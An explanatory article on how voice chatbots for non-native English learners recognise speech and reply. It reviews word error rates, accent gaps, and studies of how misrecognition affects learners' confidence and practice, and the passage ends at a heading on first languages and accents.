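# Speech recognition and synthetic voices in English-speaking chatbots for non-native learners

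## How a voice chatbot hears a learner and replies

A voice chatbot is a program that holds a spoken conversation. Schools and language apps use voice chatbots to give people learning English as a second or foreign language more time speaking it. In a class of thirty with one teacher, a chatbot can talk with every pupil at once. Researchers often shorten "first language", the language a learner grew up with, to "L1".

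Voice chatbots commonly mishear learners, particularly those with a regional accent or little English, and learners do not always understand the artificial voice that answers them. A chatbot is usually several programs working one after another, and knowing which one did what makes either problem easier to deal with.

### One answer, followed through the system

Suppose a chatbot asks Camille, an eleven-year-old French-speaking girl in her first year of English, about her family. She answers, "My little brother is always hungry," but drops the *h* in "hungry", as French speakers often do.

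The microphone in the learner's tablet picks up the sound, and the app sends it to a server in slices a few hundredths of a second long. A small program called a voice activity detector sorts the incoming slices into speech and silence. Some apps pass on only what the detector classes as speech. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, treat this as a separate source of errors, since a word that the detector drops never reaches the speech recognition software. For example, the detector can drop the end of a sentence when a child mumbles it.

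The system must also decide when Camille has finished speaking, which engineers call end-of-turn detection. *Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) describes the common method, which is to treat a stretch of silence as the end of the turn. A learner searching for a word can easily pause that long. Some systems add a second small model that estimates whether the speaker is done. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that an early guess cuts the speaker off and a late one makes the reply sluggish. If Camille hesitates before "hungry", the system may end the turn after "My little brother is always", and every later step then works from an incomplete sentence.

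Suppose she finishes speaking. The audio then goes to speech recognition software ("the recogniser"), which turns it into text. Live recognisers usually produce provisional words while the person is still talking and revise them before settling on a final version. Here the final version is "My little brother is always angry." A transcript that differs from what the learner said is called a misrecognition, and this one has one wrong word.

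The transcript goes to a large language model, the kind that answers typed questions in ChatGPT or Claude. The model writes a reply based on the transcript, the conversation so far and instructions that the app's makers prepared in advance. Duolingo says its instructions for Video Call, where learners talk to a cartoon teenager called Lily, cover Lily's personality, the learner's level, the opening greeting and the first question. The model does not receive the sound. If a learner says "My little brother is always hungry" and the transcript has "angry" instead, nothing in the text points to a mistake, because the sentence is correct English and a plausible answer to a question about family. The model might then reply "Oh dear. What makes him so angry?" instead of "Ha! What does he like to eat?"

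Text-to-speech software then reads the written reply aloud in a synthetic voice. Camille, who was ready to talk about food, hears a question about her brother's temper instead.

The mistake can also affect later conversations. After each call, Duolingo gives the transcript to a language model, which picks out facts about the learner to add to the instructions for the next call. In an app that works this way, a misheard detail, such as an angry little brother, could come up again a week later.

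### One model in place of the chain

Engineers call the arrangement above a chain, a pipeline or a cascade, and *DuplexCascade* (2026) describes most deployed systems as cascades. The alternative is a single model that takes in audio and produces audio, with no transcript in between. Such a model can also misunderstand Camille, but it doesn't have to work from a transcript that reads "angry", and it has access to tone and pacing, which a transcript leaves out. How much it uses them is less certain, since *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some of these models behave as if they transcribed internally.

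Using a single model does not by itself solve the end-of-turn problem. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode handled sound within one model but still waited for silence before answering, so a short pause could trigger an interruption. Newer "full-duplex" models process incoming speech while they are talking. Many times a second, the model determines whether to speak, keep listening or stop, so it doesn't need a separate turn detector. A chain can also support full-duplex conversation, as *DuplexCascade* shows by splitting the conversation into very small turns. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025) describes mixed designs that attach audio components to a core text model.

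According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the original ChatGPT Voice chained three models, which Advanced Voice Mode replaced with a single turn-based model. Since July 2026, ChatGPT Voice has run on GPT-Live, a full-duplex model that can listen while it speaks. GPT-Live handles listening and speaking itself but passes harder questions to a separate text model in the background.

The voice mode of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, waits for the user to finish before it replies, according to Kobsik (2026) in *Claude's voice mode now runs on Anthropic's most capable models*. The model probably writes its reply as text, which separate software then converts to speech. Willison, in *Using voice mode on Claude Mobile Apps*, noticed in May 2025 that Anthropic had added ElevenLabs as its text-to-speech supplier for the mobile apps, which makes sense only if the model works this way. Anthropic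 may have changed the system since.

Google sells developers a model that processes and generates audio directly, according to its *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview*. Its consumer app, Gemini Live, received a new speech recogniser in August 2026, according to Android Authority's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.5 Transcribe to improve real-time dialogue* (2026). The app could use the recogniser to produce its replies or only to display text on the screen.

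The language-learning app Praktika uses a chain. OpenAI's *Inside Praktika's conversational approach to language learning* (2026) describes a transcription service feeding a text model that plays the tutor. In *Live Roleplays powered by OpenAI Realtime API* (2024), Speak explained that each step of its old chain had added delay and error, and that it was moving to OpenAI's Realtime API, a service for building apps on single speech models. By September 2026 Speak had also evaluated the developer version of GPT-Live. Duolingo's account of Video Call does not make clear which design handles the audio. Vendors change designs with little announcement, so a school that wants to know which one an app uses will need to ask, and ask again after a big update.

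### What a learner or teacher can see

In a chain, the transcript is the exact text the language model replied to. If the app displays it, Camille can see the word "angry" and may be able to work out why the conversation turned. A teacher who reads the log can tell that the recogniser made the mistake and that the language model answered sensibly. OpenAI's guide *Voice agents* recommends the chained design to developers who want to inspect or alter the text between stages. Learners and teachers can check the transcript only if the app keeps it and shows it. Claude saves a voice conversation as text like any other chat, according to Anthropic's *How to choose between voice mode and dictation*.

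Even an accurate log cannot show whether Camille mispronounced "hungry" or said "angry" by mistake; for that the teacher needs the recording. Mansoor and colleagues also note that some recognisers have a setting that removes fillers, repeats and false starts, which is useful for dictating an email but makes it harder to judge a beginner's fluency from the text.

Single-model systems can also show a transcript, but the model may not use it to produce the reply. In OpenAI's Realtime API, a separate recogniser produces the transcript, and OpenAI tells developers to treat it as a "rough guide". OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) gives the example of a caller whose words appeared as "I had otoo accident" while the model correctly answered about an auto accident. In *Gemini Live API*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer reported saying "My wifi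 doesn't work" and seeing "My wife isn't well" on the display, although Gemini replied about the wifi.

So Camille might read "angry" on the screen and still get a good question about food. Or the screen might show the right words while the chatbot replies about tempers. A teacher with only the transcript would count a harmless mishearing in the first case and miss a real one in the second.

GPT-Live produces its own transcripts, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), so apps don't need a separate speech recogniser. The transcripts still don't show how the model works internally. In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can observe or tune the internal stages of models of this kind. The text also arrives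 in timestamped fragments that don't mark where a turn ends, so each app groups them into speech bubbles in its own way.

Recordings help more, and OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* explains that developers can choose to store a session for 30 days and download the audio, with the user in one channel and the chatbot in the other. A school would first need to establish whether it may legally keep recordings of children's voices. With Realtime models, the developer can also send the same model a second request to write down the last turn word for word, including grammar mistakes. OpenAI says this costs three to five times as much as the ordinary transcript, or much more if the request includes the whole conversation.

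### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recogniser is its word error rate. Someone first makes a careful human transcript of the recording, the reference transcript. A program then lines up the recogniser's output with the reference, using as few changes as possible, and counts the differences:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong words} + \text{missing words} + \text{extra words}}{\text{words in the reference transcript}}$$

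Technical papers call the three kinds of error substitutions, deletions and insertions. Camille's sentence has six words. Suppose a worse recogniser had turned it into "My brother is always very angry":

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference** | My | little | brother | is | always | | hungry |
| **Recogniser** | My | | brother | is | always | very | angry |
| **Count** | | missing | | | | extra | wrong |

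That makes three errors over six words, a word error rate of 50%. For a whole test, the program divides the total number of errors by the total number of words in the reference, which gives long answers more weight than short ones. The rate can pass 100% because extra words in the transcript count as errors but don't add to the reference word count. If a learner says "Yes" and the recogniser transcribes "Yes it is", the rate is 200%. Scorers normally ignore capitals and punctuation, but they differ on whether "7" matches "seven", so two published figures for the same recogniser may not be comparable.

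Word error rate counts every word equally, which is its main weakness for conversation. If a learner says "My little brother is always hungry," the transcripts "My brother is always hungry" and "My little brother is always angry" each contain one error in six words, about 17%, but only the second disrupts the conversation. Popoca Moran and colleagues likewise warn that a few errors in names and other critical words can matter far more than the overall rate suggests.

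The choice of reference transcript also matters, and more for learners than for fluent speakers. If Camille had said "My little brother always hungry", a literal transcript would keep her grammar, while a corrected one would add the "is" she presumably meant. A recogniser that inserts "is" makes an error against the literal transcript but not against the corrected one.

### Accent, intelligibility and comprehensibility

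A misrecognition does not necessarily mean that the learner spoke unclearly. In a 1995 article, the linguists Murray Munro and Tracey Derwing separated three things that people tend to confuse. Accent is how different a listener judges someone's speech to be from the variety the listener expects. Intelligibility is how much of the speech the listener understands correctly, which a researcher can check by having listeners write down what they heard. Comprehensibility is how easy the listener finds the speech to understand, usually rated on a scale.

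Suppose Camille also says something like "leetle" for "little" and puts a *z* in the middle of "brother". Any English speaker would notice a strong French accent. But her teacher can still write down all six words correctly, so Camille is fully intelligible to the teacher. A visitor who has never taught French children might also get all six words right, but only after puzzling for a second over the last one. Camille is just as intelligible to the visitor, but somewhat less comprehensible.

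Comparing a recogniser's output with a reference transcript is a kind of dictation test that measures the software. The word "angry" in the transcript is evidence about one recogniser on one occasion, and the teacher two metres away may have understood the learner easily. The same three terms apply when the learner listens to the synthetic voice.

### The beginner levels

Accent also reveals little about how much English someone knows. To measure that, schools in Europe and many elsewhere use the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), a Council of Europe scale that runs from A1 up to C2. A later companion volume added a level below A1.

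- **Pre-A1:** the learner can give and ask for a few basic personal details in short fixed phrases, often with the help of gestures.
- **A1:** the learner can introduce themselves and manage simple questions and answers about familiar things, provided the other person speaks slowly and clearly and is ready to help.
- **A2:** the learner can handle short, routine exchanges on everyday matters such as family, shopping or school, but usually cannot keep a conversation going unaided.

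The framework describes learners from B1 upwards as independent users. Camille, in her first year, is at A1 or just below it. App makers can include the learner's level in the language model's instructions; Duolingo shows an example that describes the learner as A2. This affects the model's choice of words. In a chain, the slow, clear speech that an A1 learner needs also depends on the text-to-speech software, which has its own settings.

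## What misrecognition does to practice and confidence

Suppose Camille, a nervous French-speaking eleven-year-old, says her brother is hungry and the chatbot asks why he is angry. She can repeat or rephrase the sentence, go along with the wrong question, switch to French or stop talking. Rephrasing can be useful practice, but it can also convince her that her English is no good. Nobody has good figures on which happens more often. Most researchers who study voice chatbots measure whether learners speak better or feel calmer after a few weeks, and few record what the recogniser got wrong.

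### Six days in four Delhi schools

The closest look at school pupils comes from Shashidhara, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Chatbots for English Speaking Practice in Multilingual Low-Resource Indian Schools*. They built a voice chatbot, ChatFriend, and took it to four low-fee private schools in Delhi that serve low- to middle-income families. English was officially the language of instruction, but teachers spoke mostly Hindi while using English textbooks. The researchers randomly selected 23 pupils from those in grades 7 and 8 whose parents had consented; 17 were in grade 8. In first-day interviews, 78% said that speaking English made them nervous, mentioning fear of mistakes and a small vocabulary.

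Pupils talked to ChatFriend by holding down a button on a tablet while they spoke. OpenAI's Whisper-1 turned the recording into text, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, wrote a reply. A filter checked the reply for unsafe content, and Google's text-to-speech software read it aloud. Both sides of the conversation also appeared on the screen as text. Pupils could speak Hindi when they got stuck. The screen then showed an English translation, and the chatbot still replied in English.

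Each pupil used ChatFriend for 15 to 20 minutes on the first day and usually for 10 to 15 minutes on each of the next five. Facilitators from the research team sat in the room, kept notes on a checklist and dealt with technical problems. They did not correct anyone's English or suggest answers, but they could encourage pupils to try again after ChatFriend misheard them. The researchers also interviewed six English teachers and five principals, one of them from a school where no pupils took part.

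Nearly all the pupils ran into recognition errors. The recogniser most often got names and Hindi loanwords wrong, and it handled Hindi-accented pronunciations poorly, such as "school" with an extra vowel at the start. When pupils switched to Hindi for a word they didn't know, the system sometimes misinterpreted the phrase or blocked it, although ChatFriend was supposed to accept Hindi.

The choice of topic probably made the first day harder than necessary. The app opened on "Best Friend" and instructed the language model to ask for the friend's name, so one of the first things many pupils had to say was a name, the kind of word the recogniser handled worst. Pupils also said very little at first. On day 1, 36% of their utterances had three tokens or fewer (a token is a word or part of one), and many of these were just "Yes", "Cricket" or a friend's name. If the recogniser misses a one-name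 answer, the language model has no other words to work from.

Holding a button avoids the end-of-turn problem, since the pupil decides when the turn is over, but about 35% of the pupils needed explicit help to work the button. If a pupil starts talking before pressing it or lets go too soon, the system misses some words, which an observer can mistake for a recognition error.

Despite all this, pupils spoke more English as the week went on. The paper reports percentages for the 17 pupils who took part on at least five days, and the numbers of pupils follow from them:

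| Language the pupil mainly used | Day 1 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5 pupils (29.4%) | 13 pupils (76.5%) |
| Hindi | 11 pupils (64.7%) | 2 pupils (11.8%) |
| A mix of the two | 1 pupil (5.9%) | 2 pupils (11.8%) |

The share of conversations in which these pupils asked the chatbot at least one question also rose, from about 36% on day 1 to 65% on day 5. A grade 7 pupil told the researchers, "Talking with the bot made me more confident to speak in class."

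The rise from 29.4% to 76.5% is large, but it excludes the six pupils who came less often, and it has several possible explanations. Pupils may have gained confidence in English. They may also have got used to the tablet, the button and the adult taking notes. Or they may have learned that Hindi didn't work very well, in which case recognition failures pushed some of them into English.

One researcher read the facilitators' notes for every session and scored each pupil's mood from 1 (fear, frustration, wanting to stop) to 5 (enthusiasm and high confidence). Three pupils went from low or mixed scores to high ones and largely stayed there, four climbed steadily, and three held level. Another four improved until the middle of the week but ended it low, and six started out excited and then dipped or swung up and down. Two had attended too few sessions to classify. These groups include only 22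 of the 23 pupils. The paper's separate breakdown by gender covers all 23 and puts eleven pupils, not ten, in the two groups whose mood rose and then fell. On either count, those groups made up about half the class. The younger pupils wavered more, with five of the six in grade 7 in those two groups, although six pupils are too few to prove much.

Some of the pupils whose mood fell blamed the recogniser. By day 5, one said, "I wanted to end the conversation quickly because of misinterpretations." Another was irritated by the chatbot's slow answers. Shashidhara and colleagues conclude that confidence gained with the chatbot is fragile, and that setbacks often coincided with recognition errors, delays and trouble with the microphone button.

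That may well be right, but the way they scored mood makes the link look firmer than it is. Before giving a score, the researcher read notes that included the facilitators' comments on technical problems. Someone who has just read that the chatbot froze twice may score the session lower, even if the pupil didn't much mind. The scale also mixes different feelings. A 2 could mean boredom, hesitancy or visible nervousness, so a pupil who dropped from 4 to 2 might have lost confidence or just grown bored with talking about cricket. Teachers had predicted on the first day that pupils would lose interest.

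### When the pupil doesn't understand the chatbot

The pupils in Delhi also misunderstood the chatbot. The researchers scored its replies and the pupils' sentences with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses sentence and word length to estimate the American school grade a reader would need. The replies scored at 12th grade, near the end of secondary school, and the pupils' English scored at 2nd grade. Of the pupils' vocabulary, 85% was at A1, the beginner level of the CEFR. The chatbot averaged 29 tokens a turn, and the pupils averaged 5.

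This happened even though the instructions to the language model included the pupil's grade and examples of suitable questions for it. The instructions for one topic also specified short, simple words and sentences. Telling the chatbot to keep its language simple is therefore not enough, and somebody has to check what it says. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models may follow such instructions better, which is easy to check with a few conversations.

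Pupils had trouble with the voice as well as with difficult sentences. Teachers found the voice "too fast, with an unfamiliar accent", and pupils asked for adjustable speed and a Hindi accent. One principal warned that some pupils may "switch off the moment they cannot parse the audio."

It is hard to tell from an observer's notes whether the recogniser misheard the pupil or the pupil misunderstood the chatbot. A pupil who doesn't follow a question may answer a different one, and the chatbot's next reply will then seem out of place even if the recogniser transcribed the answer perfectly. A facilitator who sees only the muddled exchange could easily blame the recogniser.

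### What the Delhi study can support

The Delhi study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the same pupils would have changed after six days of chatting with a classmate. The researchers also gave no speaking test before or after. The study provides good evidence of what pupils did and said during the week, but no evidence of how much English they learned. The researchers acknowledge this and describe their percentages as showing broad themes rather than precise rates.

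The study also doesn't show that recognition errors alone caused the harm. Facilitators reported network delays or system errors in nearly half the sessions, some of which ended early as a result. The microphone button, the difficult replies and the fast voice could also have frustrated pupils, and a pupil could have faced all of these problems on the same afternoon.

A count of errors for each pupil would have helped most. The facilitators' checklist included questions about how often the chatbot misunderstood, with answers from "not at all" to "a lot", and whether the text on the screen matched what the pupil had said. But the researchers published neither a tally of the answers nor a word error rate. Without those, we cannot tell whether the pupils who became discouraged were the ones whose speech was misrecognised most.

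A friendly adult's presence matters too. A facilitator could say "You can speak again" when a pupil fell silent, which a chatbot at home may not do. Still, 65% of the pupils wanted to use ChatFriend at home, where their classmates couldn't listen. Some pupils might take more risks when practising alone, while others might give up sooner when something goes wrong.

The errors may still have mattered, but pupils found them bearable. At the end of the first day, after a session full of misheard names, 78% of them gave the flow of the conversation four or five stars out of five, and nobody gave it fewer than three. They were giving these ratings to the people who had brought the chatbot, which may have made them more generous.

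### Leaving early and taking the blame

Younger children may show frustration by quitting. *SingaKids* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a talking tutor that asks children about a picture in English, Mandarin, Malay or Tamil. The team tested it in Singapore with 35 pupils in the first two grades of primary school, with parents there to guide them. In some cases, background noise and the children's way of speaking caused more recognition errors, which made communication worse. Some children also left the session when they had persistent difficulties, even though the tutor offered hints and encouragement.

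The researchers list those two observations separately, and they do not say how many children left or what the difficulties were. A six-year-old might leave because the tutor keeps mishearing her, or because she can't think of the word for what the man in the picture is doing. The researchers suggest the tutor should give such children an example answer before they get frustrated, and they think pupils this young need a parent nearby in any case.

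An older learner may keep using the chatbot but be misled about their own mistakes. Jin and Min (2026), in *Affective pathways in human–AI interaction*, surveyed 205 Chinese university students who used AI tools on their own to learn Korean, and interviewed nine of them. One interviewee recalled that when the AI got something wrong, "I thought it was my mistake," and then couldn't go on speaking. Another also stopped speaking, after a teacher corrected something they had practised and the AI had called correct. A third worried about learning things incorrectly.

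These students were talking about AI mistakes in general, and none mentioned speech recognition. Most were also advanced learners, but a beginner like Camille is less able to tell whether a mistake is hers or the chatbot's.

The survey also suggests that greater confidence doesn't always come with less anxiety. Students who used AI more tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), but they were no less anxious (0.03). In the interviews, students liked that an AI doesn't laugh at mistakes, but some were still nervous about talking to people, who ask unexpected questions. Jin and Min asked everything in a single survey, so it is possible that confident students simply use AI more.

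Repeated mishearing could also change what learners think good English is. Jeon, Lee and Coronel-Molina (2024), in *Rethinking AI*, collected reflection papers from 38 students who had used a speech-recognition chatbot, and interviewed seven of them. They worked from a "Global Englishes" perspective, which treats varieties of English around the world as legitimate rather than as failed attempts at British or American English. In their view, recognisers in such chatbots are tuned mainly to native speakers' pronunciation, and the one they studied hindered bringing diverse kinds of English into teaching. The students talked about English as a school subject with fixed content to master rather than as a language that changes.

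A chatbot might plausibly teach that lesson. If it recognises "brother" only when Camille says it like a newsreader, she will conclude that this is the right way to say it, although her teacher has understood her all along. However, the students wrote their reflections after using the chatbot, and years of English exams could have given them the same idea beforehand. TESOL's *Critical Digital Applications of Generative AI in L2 Classrooms*, an article for English teachers, warns more broadly that students often take feedback from speech recognition as objective, and may read repeated corrections as proof of a personal deficiency. The article cites Jeon and colleagues for this, so it adds no separate evidence.

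Teachers may share speech recognition's bias towards native English. Lee and Jeon, in *Addressing automatic speech recognition for ELT from a Global Englishes perspective*, used interviews and journals with 23 Korean trainee teachers to explore whether questioning the technology's bias would make them more aware of other varieties of English.

### Learners who gained from chatbots

Despite these worries, learners did well in a good deal of research. According to Shashidhara and colleagues, three meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) from 2023 and 2024 found an average effect of about g = 0.50 for language learning with chatbots. The measure g is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 would put the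 average chatbot user ahead of about 69% of the comparison group.

That average covers both typed and spoken chatbots, and the effects varied with the task and with how learners interacted with the program. On voice, the Delhi researchers cite a review of 57 studies that found speaking made the conversation feel more authentic but led to more recognition problems, especially for young and non-native speakers.

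*Research on the impact of artificial intelligence* (Wang, Cui and Pan, 2026) found a similar pattern in 21 studies of AI tools and anxiety about learning English. Fifteen of them looked at anxiety about speaking, which fell in 13 and rose slightly in two. The review only counts how many studies found a rise or a fall and does not calculate an average effect, so a tiny drop counts the same as a large one. It also describes a 12-week study of the chatbot Replika in which students' speaking improved but their anxiety didn't necessarily fall.

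Wang and colleagues suggest why anxiety rose in two of the studies. One ran for 13 weeks, and most of its students disliked talking to the chatbot. In the other, students grew more worried about what teachers and classmates would think of them. The reviewers also mention technical problems, namely slow responses, unstable connections and replies that stray from the topic. They say little about recognition errors, which may mean that the errors didn't matter much or that the original researchers never asked about them.

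Schools should also consider that 16 of the 21 studies recruited university-level students, while only one each covered primary, lower secondary and upper secondary pupils. University students have usually had years of English and have chosen to continue studying, neither of which is true of Camille.

One of the strongest results for speaking practice comes from this older group. Jia, Chen and Wang (2026), in *AI-Mediated Informal Digital Learning of English for Speaking Development*, followed 89 students at a Chinese university for 12 weeks. Forty-five of them talked to ChatGPT's voice mode twice a week for roughly 15 minutes, about six hours in total. They told it to act as a speaking partner, ask one question at a time and give brief feedback after each answer. The other 44 spent about the same time on pair discussions and role-plays with classmates. The researchers tested everyone before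 the course, after it and ten weeks later, using the speaking part of a Cambridge English exam (scored from 0 to 20) and an 18-item anxiety questionnaire.

| Average score | Before | After 12 weeks | 10 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking, ChatGPT group | 10.84 | 15.92 | 15.31 |
| Speaking, classmates group | 10.66 | 11.74 | 11.48 |
| Anxiety, ChatGPT group | 60.11 | 45.38 | 46.57 |
| Anxiety, classmates group | 60.68 | 57.92 | 58.46 |

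After 12 weeks, the ChatGPT group spoke better (g = 2.22) and was less anxious (g = −1.97) than the other group. Ten weeks later, the gaps were still 2.02 and −1.80. These effects are about four times the average from the meta-analyses. If the speaking result is taken at face value, the average ChatGPT user spoke better than almost 99% of the other group after six hours of practice.

The chatbot alone probably did not produce this result. The researchers did not assign students to groups at random, although the two groups started out with similar scores. The ChatGPT group also got feedback after every answer, which classmates rarely give. The students reported their own anxiety, knowing which kind of practice they had done, and the researchers acknowledge that novelty or the students' expectations could have played a part. The researchers had no system logs and did not measure recognition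 errors, so the study cannot show how often ChatGPT misheard the students.

Susoy (2026), in *Reducing anxiety and enhancing performance*, found a smaller effect when comparing speaking exams led by a chatbot with exams led by people. The 48 students, all training to be English teachers at a Turkish university, took both kinds, and half started with the chatbot. They were slightly less anxious before the chatbot exam, scoring 98.48 against 102.94 on a questionnaire that runs from 33 to 165. Susoy reports an effect of d = 0.39 (a measure similar to g), which divides the 4.46-point gap by how much the difference varied from student to student. Dividing the gap by the spread of the anxiety scores themselves gives a small effect of about 0.17.

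The students filled in the questionnaire before each exam, so it did not measure their reaction to being misheard by the chatbot. When Susoy interviewed 11 of them afterwards, several said the AI made them anxious because it was strict and unfamiliar, and that human examiners put them at ease. Some of the figures in Susoy's text, including the average anxiety score before the chatbot exam, disagree with those in the tables, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

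Susoy also cites earlier research on Korean university students in AI-led speaking tests. They were less anxious than with human examiners, but some felt frustrated or disconnected when the system failed to recognise non-standard pronunciation. A learner could plausibly feel both relieved that nobody is judging her and annoyed that the system doesn't recognise her speech during the same test.

The usual questionnaires don't measure that kind of annoyance well. Gao (2022), in *Scales assessing L2 speaking anxiety*, explains that many of them derive from a 33-item scale of anxiety in language classes. It asks students how far they agree with statements such as "In language class, I can get so nervous I forget things I know." Susoy used a scale of this kind, and Jia and colleagues adapted an 18-item version. Such scales are a sensible way to find out whether someone dreads speaking in class,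 but they were not designed to measure how a learner feels when a chatbot repeatedly gets a friend's name wrong.

Still, the chatbots in these studies presumably misheard people now and then, and on average the learners improved anyway. So recognition errors don't seem to eliminate the benefit, at least for university students. But an average can hide differences between learners. Among the Delhi pupils, use of English rose sharply overall, while the mood of about half of them rose and then fell.

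### The missing experiment

To isolate the effect of misrecognition, researchers need to compare learners who met many errors with learners who met few. Asano, Litman and colleagues (2023) came close to this in *Impact of Experiencing Misrecognition by Teachable Agents on Learning and Rapport*. A teachable agent is a program that learners instruct, based on the idea that explaining something is a good way to learn it. Recognition errors changed the flow of learners' conversations with the agent, but the researchers found no relation between those changes and how much people learned or how well they got on with it.

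This is the most direct evidence against the idea that mishearing is harmful, but the work seems not to have involved language learners, for whom the point of the exercise is to be understood. Learners may blame their own English when a program mishears them, while someone explaining a sum may blame the program.

The researchers were also analysing errors that occurred naturally, which do not affect people at random. In an English class, the pupils a recogniser mishears most are likely to be those who speak quietly or know the least English, and they may already be the most nervous. Errors could therefore be linked to low confidence even if they did no harm. Conversely, if the least fluent pupils have the most room to improve, their progress could hide real harm from the errors.

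An experiment could separate these things by varying the recogniser's accuracy. Researchers would have all learners use the same chatbot, but randomly give each learner either an accurate transcript or one with, say, every tenth word wrong. They could compare how long people kept talking, how much they said in each turn and whether they came back the next day, which would reveal more than a questionnaire about language classes. A brief search found no experiment of this kind that measured learners' confidence or persistence.

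## How often learners are misheard

Nearly every pupil in the Delhi schools ran into recognition errors, but the researchers did not publish a count. Other researchers have counted errors, mostly in recordings of adults. In tests from 2025 and 2026, widely used recognisers got roughly 4% to 16% of adult learners' words wrong, compared with about 1% to 7% for native speakers. Much of that range is due to the task, because recognisers make far fewer errors when learners read aloud than when they talk freely. First language, level of English and the choice of recogniser also affect the error rate. Children and beginners seem to be misheard more often, but figures for them are scarce.

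### Reading aloud and talking freely

*Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Roll and Graham, August 2025) reports one of the broadest comparisons, testing ten recognisers on seven collections of recorded speech that together cover more than 300 varieties of English. Six of the recognisers were versions of OpenAI's Whisper, three came from NVIDIA's Canary family, and one was Microsoft's Phi-4.

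In one of the collections, the Speech Accent Archive, everyone reads the same 69-word paragraph about things to fetch from a shop, after a minute to look it over and ask about unfamiliar words. By contrast, another collection comes from Speak & Improve, an online platform where learners practise speaking. They answer short questions, give an opinion for a minute or explain a diagram, according to *Data Augmentation for Spoken Grammatical Error Correction* (2025).

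A tuned version of Whisper's large model got 3.7% of learners' words wrong in the set paragraph and 12.9% in the practice recordings. For NVIDIA's Canary-1B, the figures were 4.0% and 16.7%.

An error rate of 3.7% means two or three wrong words in the paragraph. In a conversation, it matters more whether a whole answer is transcribed correctly. If errors fell evenly across words, a ten-word answer would have about a 69% chance of containing no mistakes at a 3.7% error rate, and about a 25% chance at 13%. Real errors cluster, so more answers than that will be free of mistakes, and the rest will contain more mistakes each.

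Talking to a chatbot is much more like making the practice recordings than reading the paragraph, so 13% is the better guide. Part of the difference may come from the speakers rather than the task, though, because different people made the two sets of recordings and their English may have differed. The scoring may also make free speech look worse than it is. Roll and Graham removed punctuation and digits before comparing transcripts, but they left fillers in. If a learner says "um, seven" and the recogniser writes "7", the scoring can count two words as missing, although a chatbot would have understood.

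The choice of recogniser mattered even more on a private Cambridge collection of recordings of learners taking speaking assessments, where the tuned Whisper model got 14.3% of the words wrong and the smallest Canary model got 38.8% wrong.

### Two ways to measure the accent gap

An accent gap is the difference in word error rate between two groups of speakers. Researchers report it in percentage points or as a ratio, and one can shrink while the other grows. Roll and Graham's results for the set paragraph illustrate this well because native speakers and learners read the same words. Whisper comes in several sizes, and the larger ones are generally more accurate.

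| Whisper version (tested 2025) | Native speakers | Learners | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 3.6% | 11.9% | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Base | 2.5% | 9.4% | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Small | 1.3% | 5.6% | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Medium | 1.0% | 4.6% | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Large | 0.9% | 4.2% | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Large, tuned | 0.8% | 3.7% | 2.9 | 4.6 |

The tuned large model is better than the tiny model, and its gap in points is much smaller, at 2.9 (3.7 − 0.8) compared with 8.3 (11.9 − 3.6). But its gap is larger as a ratio, at 4.6 compared with 3.3.

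The tiny model would make about eight errors when a learner reads the paragraph, and the tuned model would make two or three. For a native speaker, the number would fall from two or three to about one in every two readings. The tuned model makes fewer errors for both, but the relative gap is wider. It makes between four and five errors for a learner for every one it makes for a native speaker, compared with about three for the tiny model.

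Roll and Graham stress the ratio because they want to know who benefits as recognisers improve. Between the tiny and the tuned model, native speakers' errors fell by 78% and learners' by 69%. They call this "conformation bias", meaning that as developers optimise recognisers for the majority's speech, other speakers benefit less from each improvement. The ratio also matters when judging advertised accuracy, because a supplier that quotes a 1% error rate has probably measured it on native speakers, and a school shouldn't expect anything close to that for its learners.

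However, the ratio is sensitive to tiny changes when native speakers' error rates are close to zero. A rate published as 0.8% could be anything from 0.75% to 0.85%, and that rounding alone could put the tuned model's ratio anywhere from about 4.3 to 5. In this table, the ratio also stops growing once the model reaches medium size.

The larger gaps that Roll and Graham highlight need more caution. They report that learners' error rate was 244% higher than native speakers' with Whisper-tiny and 504% higher with Whisper-medium, or about 3.4 and 6 times the native rate. Those figures closely match averages across several of their collections. The native speakers in those averages only read aloud, while the learners also answered questions and sat assessments, so part of the reported gap comes from the difference between reading and talking.

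*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ratio between two groups' error rates can be misleading by itself. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine recognisers on American speakers who all read from the same set of sentences. Wav2Vec2, an older model, got 41.6% of Black speakers' words wrong and 26.3% of white speakers', a ratio of 1.6. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a recent model from Alibaba, got 8.5% and 2.8% wrong, a ratio of 3.0. Wav2Vec2 was far worse for both groups, although its lower ratio makes it look fairer. The paper recommends reporting each group's error rate along with a relative measure. A school choosing a chatbot for learners should look first at the recogniser's error rate on learners' speech.

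### First languages and accents

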